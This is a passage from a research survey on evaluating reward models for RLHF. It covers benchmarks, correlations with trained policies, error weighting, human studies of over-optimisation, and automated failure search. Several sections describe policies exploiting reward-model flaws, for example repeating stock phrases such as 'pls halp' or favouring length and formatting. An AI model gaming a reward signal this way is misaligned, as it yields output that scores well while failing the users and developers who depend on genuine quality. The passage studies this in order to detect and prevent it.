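Broad benchmarks cover many more kinds of error. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them from real conversations with language models. These prompts had not been released before, so reward models were unlikely to have trained on them. The responses came from 20 language models and people.

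| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly altered version of the prompt |
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error |
| Safety | 450 | It complies when it should refuse, or the reverse |
| Maths | 183 | The final answer is wrong |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Ties | 102 | It is wrong, while several other answers are equally right |

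In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to give the one correct response the highest score out of four, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

Two of the domains work much like probes. Focus resembles OpenAI's test with wrong titles, although its wrong responses are closer to the subject. Ties includes an invariance test. For "Name a color of the rainbow", the reward model should score every correct colour above every incorrect one, and the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest incorrect score should be larger than the spread among the correct colours. If red scores 2.0, green 1.2 and brown 0.9, the ranking is right, but the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the spread of 0.8.

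The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the paper's table with 84.1 per cent, though Fein and colleagues give 89.4 per cent for the same model. It scored 98.4 per cent on Focus and 66.3 per cent on precise instructions. A developer could not tell from either figure that moving the correct option in a list could change the model's accuracy on maths problems by 24 points.

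Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to edited responses because artificial errors may not look like the ones language models make. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, uses only unedited responses. One part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model. The team left out most prompts that the model nearly always got right or wrong.

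The human votes can favour the same spurious features as the training data, such as length. The checkable answers help guard against this. The NaiveVerbosityModel baseline, which presumably just favours longer responses, chose the correct response in only 46 per cent of these pairs, and in 31 per cent on coding problems.

### How well benchmark scores predict a trained policy

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling by using 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from the same language model on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose, which is good evidence that the benchmark helps to separate strong from weak reward models for this use. But the 113 models covered a wide range of scores, so a developer choosing among the best few can expect a weaker correlation.

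Benchmark scores predicted much less about the results of reinforcement learning. The team trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. When the reward model and policy were well matched, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, which performed about as well as one trained directly on the same preference data (average 60.3).

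The language model that the reward model was built from mattered more. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. It also fell when the two were trained on different kinds of prompts. The team therefore recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

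These results may also understate the harm a reward model can do. The team reported the best checkpoint from each training run, which leaves out any decline after the peak, where over-optimisation would appear.

Frick and colleagues had people judge policies trained with different reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each labelled their own set of chosen and rejected pairs from these responses. The researchers then trained Llama on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a policy from such pairs. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting policies and three unmodified models.

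The policies scored between 1172 and 1216, so on the usual Elo scale the best would win about 56 per cent of comparisons with the worst. Four scored below the untrained starting model's 1178, but those differences were within the margin of error.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80. The team suggests that a policy can exploit weakness in any one category. This is plausible, but with nine reward models the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95, so the increase is little evidence that accuracy in the weaker categories is the better predictor.

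Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the users' preferences. The nine reward models all came from near the top of that benchmark, and such a narrow range can weaken or even reverse a correlation that holds more widely. The result is still a problem for developers, because they usually choose among the top-scoring models.

In this experiment the policies learned from responses that the starting model had already written, so they had little chance to find text that the reward models overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm such as PPO, where the policy keeps writing new responses, may need different qualities in a reward model.

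*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for the preferences of individual users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. As in the other two studies, the people who built the benchmark also chose the tasks used to validate it.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Choosing a reward model by its accuracy can go badly wrong. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

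The team also checked whether the reward models gave good reasons for their correct verdicts, using Gemini 3 Pro to compare each explanation with a reference explanation. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the better reply is sympathetic but also includes a bulleted list. A reward model may choose that reply because of the bullets rather than the sympathy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with a poor reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with a poor reason, RRM-32B |
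|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A reward model can become more accurate while giving worse reasons for its verdicts. Training a 14-billion-parameter model only to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but also raised its share of poor reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent, a much larger change.

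Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, so it may favour explanations that resemble its own. It also had by far the lowest share of poor reasons when the team tested it as a reward model. In addition, a written explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict. A probe could check this by removing the bullets from the sympathetic reply and seeing whether the reward model still chooses it.

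*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the most accurate reward model need not be the best one for training. Which one is best can depend on when training stops. A policy trained with a specially trained reward model that reasons before its verdict reached a higher peak rating (803) than a policy trained with the ordinary version of that reward model. By step 460, however, the first policy had fallen to 501, while the second was at 542.

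### Why some errors matter more than others

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors affect the policy more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In its simplest setting, training pushes a response up or down in proportion to its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score.

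A common, mediocre answer can therefore attract a policy more strongly than a rare, excellent one. In this invented example, the policy's average true reward is 0.35. The last two columns show that the average falls to 0.05 if the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push | Reward with the error | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
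| Excellent | 0.05 | 1.0 | +0.03 | 1.0 | +0.05 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.5 | +0.09 | 0.0 | −0.03 |
| Poor | 0.35 | 0.0 | −0.12 | 0.0 | −0.02 |

The error lowers accuracy because the reward model no longer ranks the mediocre answer above the poor one. But it also stops the policy from settling on the mediocre answer and speeds up its progress towards the excellent one.

Other errors make almost no difference. If a response scores below the policy's starting average, training will generally make it less likely, whatever its exact score. The exception is an excellent response that the reward model underrates, because the policy may never learn to write it.

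Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect. This might seem to contradict the example in which repetition grows from 1 to 97 per cent, but Shang and colleagues prove it only for responses whose starting probability is below

2ε / (Δ e^(10B²T)).

Here ε is the permitted difference between the resulting policies, Δ is the largest error in the reward, B measures the size of the responses' features, and T is the length of training. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 0.4 and B = T = 1, the limit is about two in a million. A fault that occurs in 1 per cent of responses far exceeds this limit, and longer training lowers it.

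The team used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but some correlations were still weak. The same reasoning applies to probes, so a failure deserves the most weight when it involves a stock phrase that the policy already uses often.

### When reward and human preference came apart

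Stiennon and colleagues tested over-optimisation with human judges in 2020. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model and varied β, so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

With light optimisation, people liked the summaries more. As optimisation increased, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, people liked the summaries less as the predicted preference rose. Such direct evidence is still scarce. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of over-optimisation used a synthetic setting because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

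The 2020 study also measured how often the larger reward model agreed with labellers about two summaries from the same policy.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Reward model and labellers agree | Labellers agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B optimised | 62.3% | 60.4% |

The reward model's agreement fell by 7.4 points on the optimised policy's summaries, while agreement among the labellers fell by 10.4 points. The optimised summaries were probably closer in quality, so people also found them harder to tell apart. Relative to the labellers, the reward model did slightly better on these summaries than on the supervised ones, so its drop in agreement doesn't by itself show that it had become less reliable.

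The optimised policy in the table was successful, in that people preferred its summaries to the references, but the same measurement could miss severe over-optimisation. If a share p of a policy's responses has a fault, and responses are independent, a pair contains exactly one faulty response with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50 per cent when p is 50 per cent, but only 2 per cent when p is 1 or 99 per cent. Once nearly every summary ends with "pls halp", comparing two of them reveals little about whether the reward model favours that ending, so the developer needs to compare them with summaries from the starting policy.

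### Do probes predict training results?

Zang and colleagues tried to show that their audit predicts what happens in training. They chose five low-risk reward models, whose confidence barely fell under the audit's edits, and five high-risk ones. They trained two policies against each reward model. They trained the first normally, and the second on prompts with added noise such as typing errors, instructing it to write responses with features such as extra length or formatting. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses on logic, accuracy and depth.

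The second policy tended to win less often when the reward model's risk was higher. The rank correlation was −0.881, but the way the team chose the reward models inflates it. If both measures were normally distributed and the ten models were the five safest and five riskiest of the 26, a correlation of about −0.78 across all 26 would be enough to produce −0.881 among the ten. We also can't tell from these ten models whether the audit separates reward models with similar risks. If the second policy won more often with every low-risk model than with any high-risk one, but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average −0.76.

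The policies also trained on chat data from the same benchmark as the audit, with the same kinds of edits. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that reward models disturbed by certain edits are worse at training policies when those edits are present. It doesn't test whether the audit predicts other faults, or show which reward model produces the best policy. Each policy competed only with the other policy trained with the same reward model, so a reward model could have low risk and still produce two equally bad policies.

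Six of the audited reward models also appear in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, which allows a rough check. The table shows the average of each model's ten effect sizes in the audit and the Chatbot Arena score of the policy it helped to train. A higher effect size means the edits lowered the reward model's confidence more.

| Reward model | Average effect size | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
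| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.02 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.05 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.19 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.25 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.25 | 1200 |

The two reward models with the largest effects in the audit produced the best policies in ordinary training, the opposite of what we'd expect if the audit predicted training results. The rank correlation between effect size and policy quality is +0.62, though with six models this could easily be chance. The two experiments also used different algorithms, and ordinary prompts seldom contain the audit's edits. The comparison doesn't refute the result of Zang and colleagues, but it gives no reason to choose a reward model for ordinary training by its average audit result.

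The edits in *reWordBench* changed which reward model ranked first, but that doesn't show that the new top model would train a better policy. InternLM2-20B was among the most robust models in that suite, but Chatbot Arena users did not prefer the policy it helped train to the starting model. A stronger test would choose reward models at random, train policies on ordinary prompts, and compare how well held-out accuracy and pass rates predict how well those policies perform.

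### Searching for failures automatically

A third method searches for text that a particular reward model misjudges. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with controlled decoding, which uses a score to steer a language model as it generates text. The language model proposes likely next tokens, and the search favours those that the reward model scores wrongly.

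The search for good responses that score too low starts with a language model trained to write good responses and steers it towards low scores. The search for bad responses that score too high starts with a model trained on reversed preferences and steers it towards high scores. In both searches, a response counts as a failure only if it is still clearly good or bad and the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of its original counterpart.

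The team tested controlled decoding on 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on two sets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They compared it with random edits and with edits in which a language model changed named attributes of a response. All three methods found bad responses that scored too high. But the random and attribute-based edits mostly failed to find good responses that scored too low, and controlled decoding succeeded more often.

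Hand-written probes would probably miss many of these underrated responses too. Most probes damage a good text or add something superficial to it, so they test only the faults the tester has in mind. Watching a policy during training wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a policy that learns to avoid an underrated kind of answer stops writing it. Overrated phrases are easier to notice because a policy that exploits one will use it repeatedly.

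The search finds failures but doesn't explain them, so someone still has to read them and work out what they have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that it can't find every failure. The share of searches that succeed also doesn't measure how often a policy would produce such text. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained the reward models on the failures they found, the models became more robust on average to added length, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters.

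The search also needs a reliable way to tell whether a response is good. The team used Gemini, a language model from Google, for this. If Gemini and the reward model share a bias, such as one toward polite refusals, Gemini's judgments will match the reward model's mistakes, and the search won't count them as failures.
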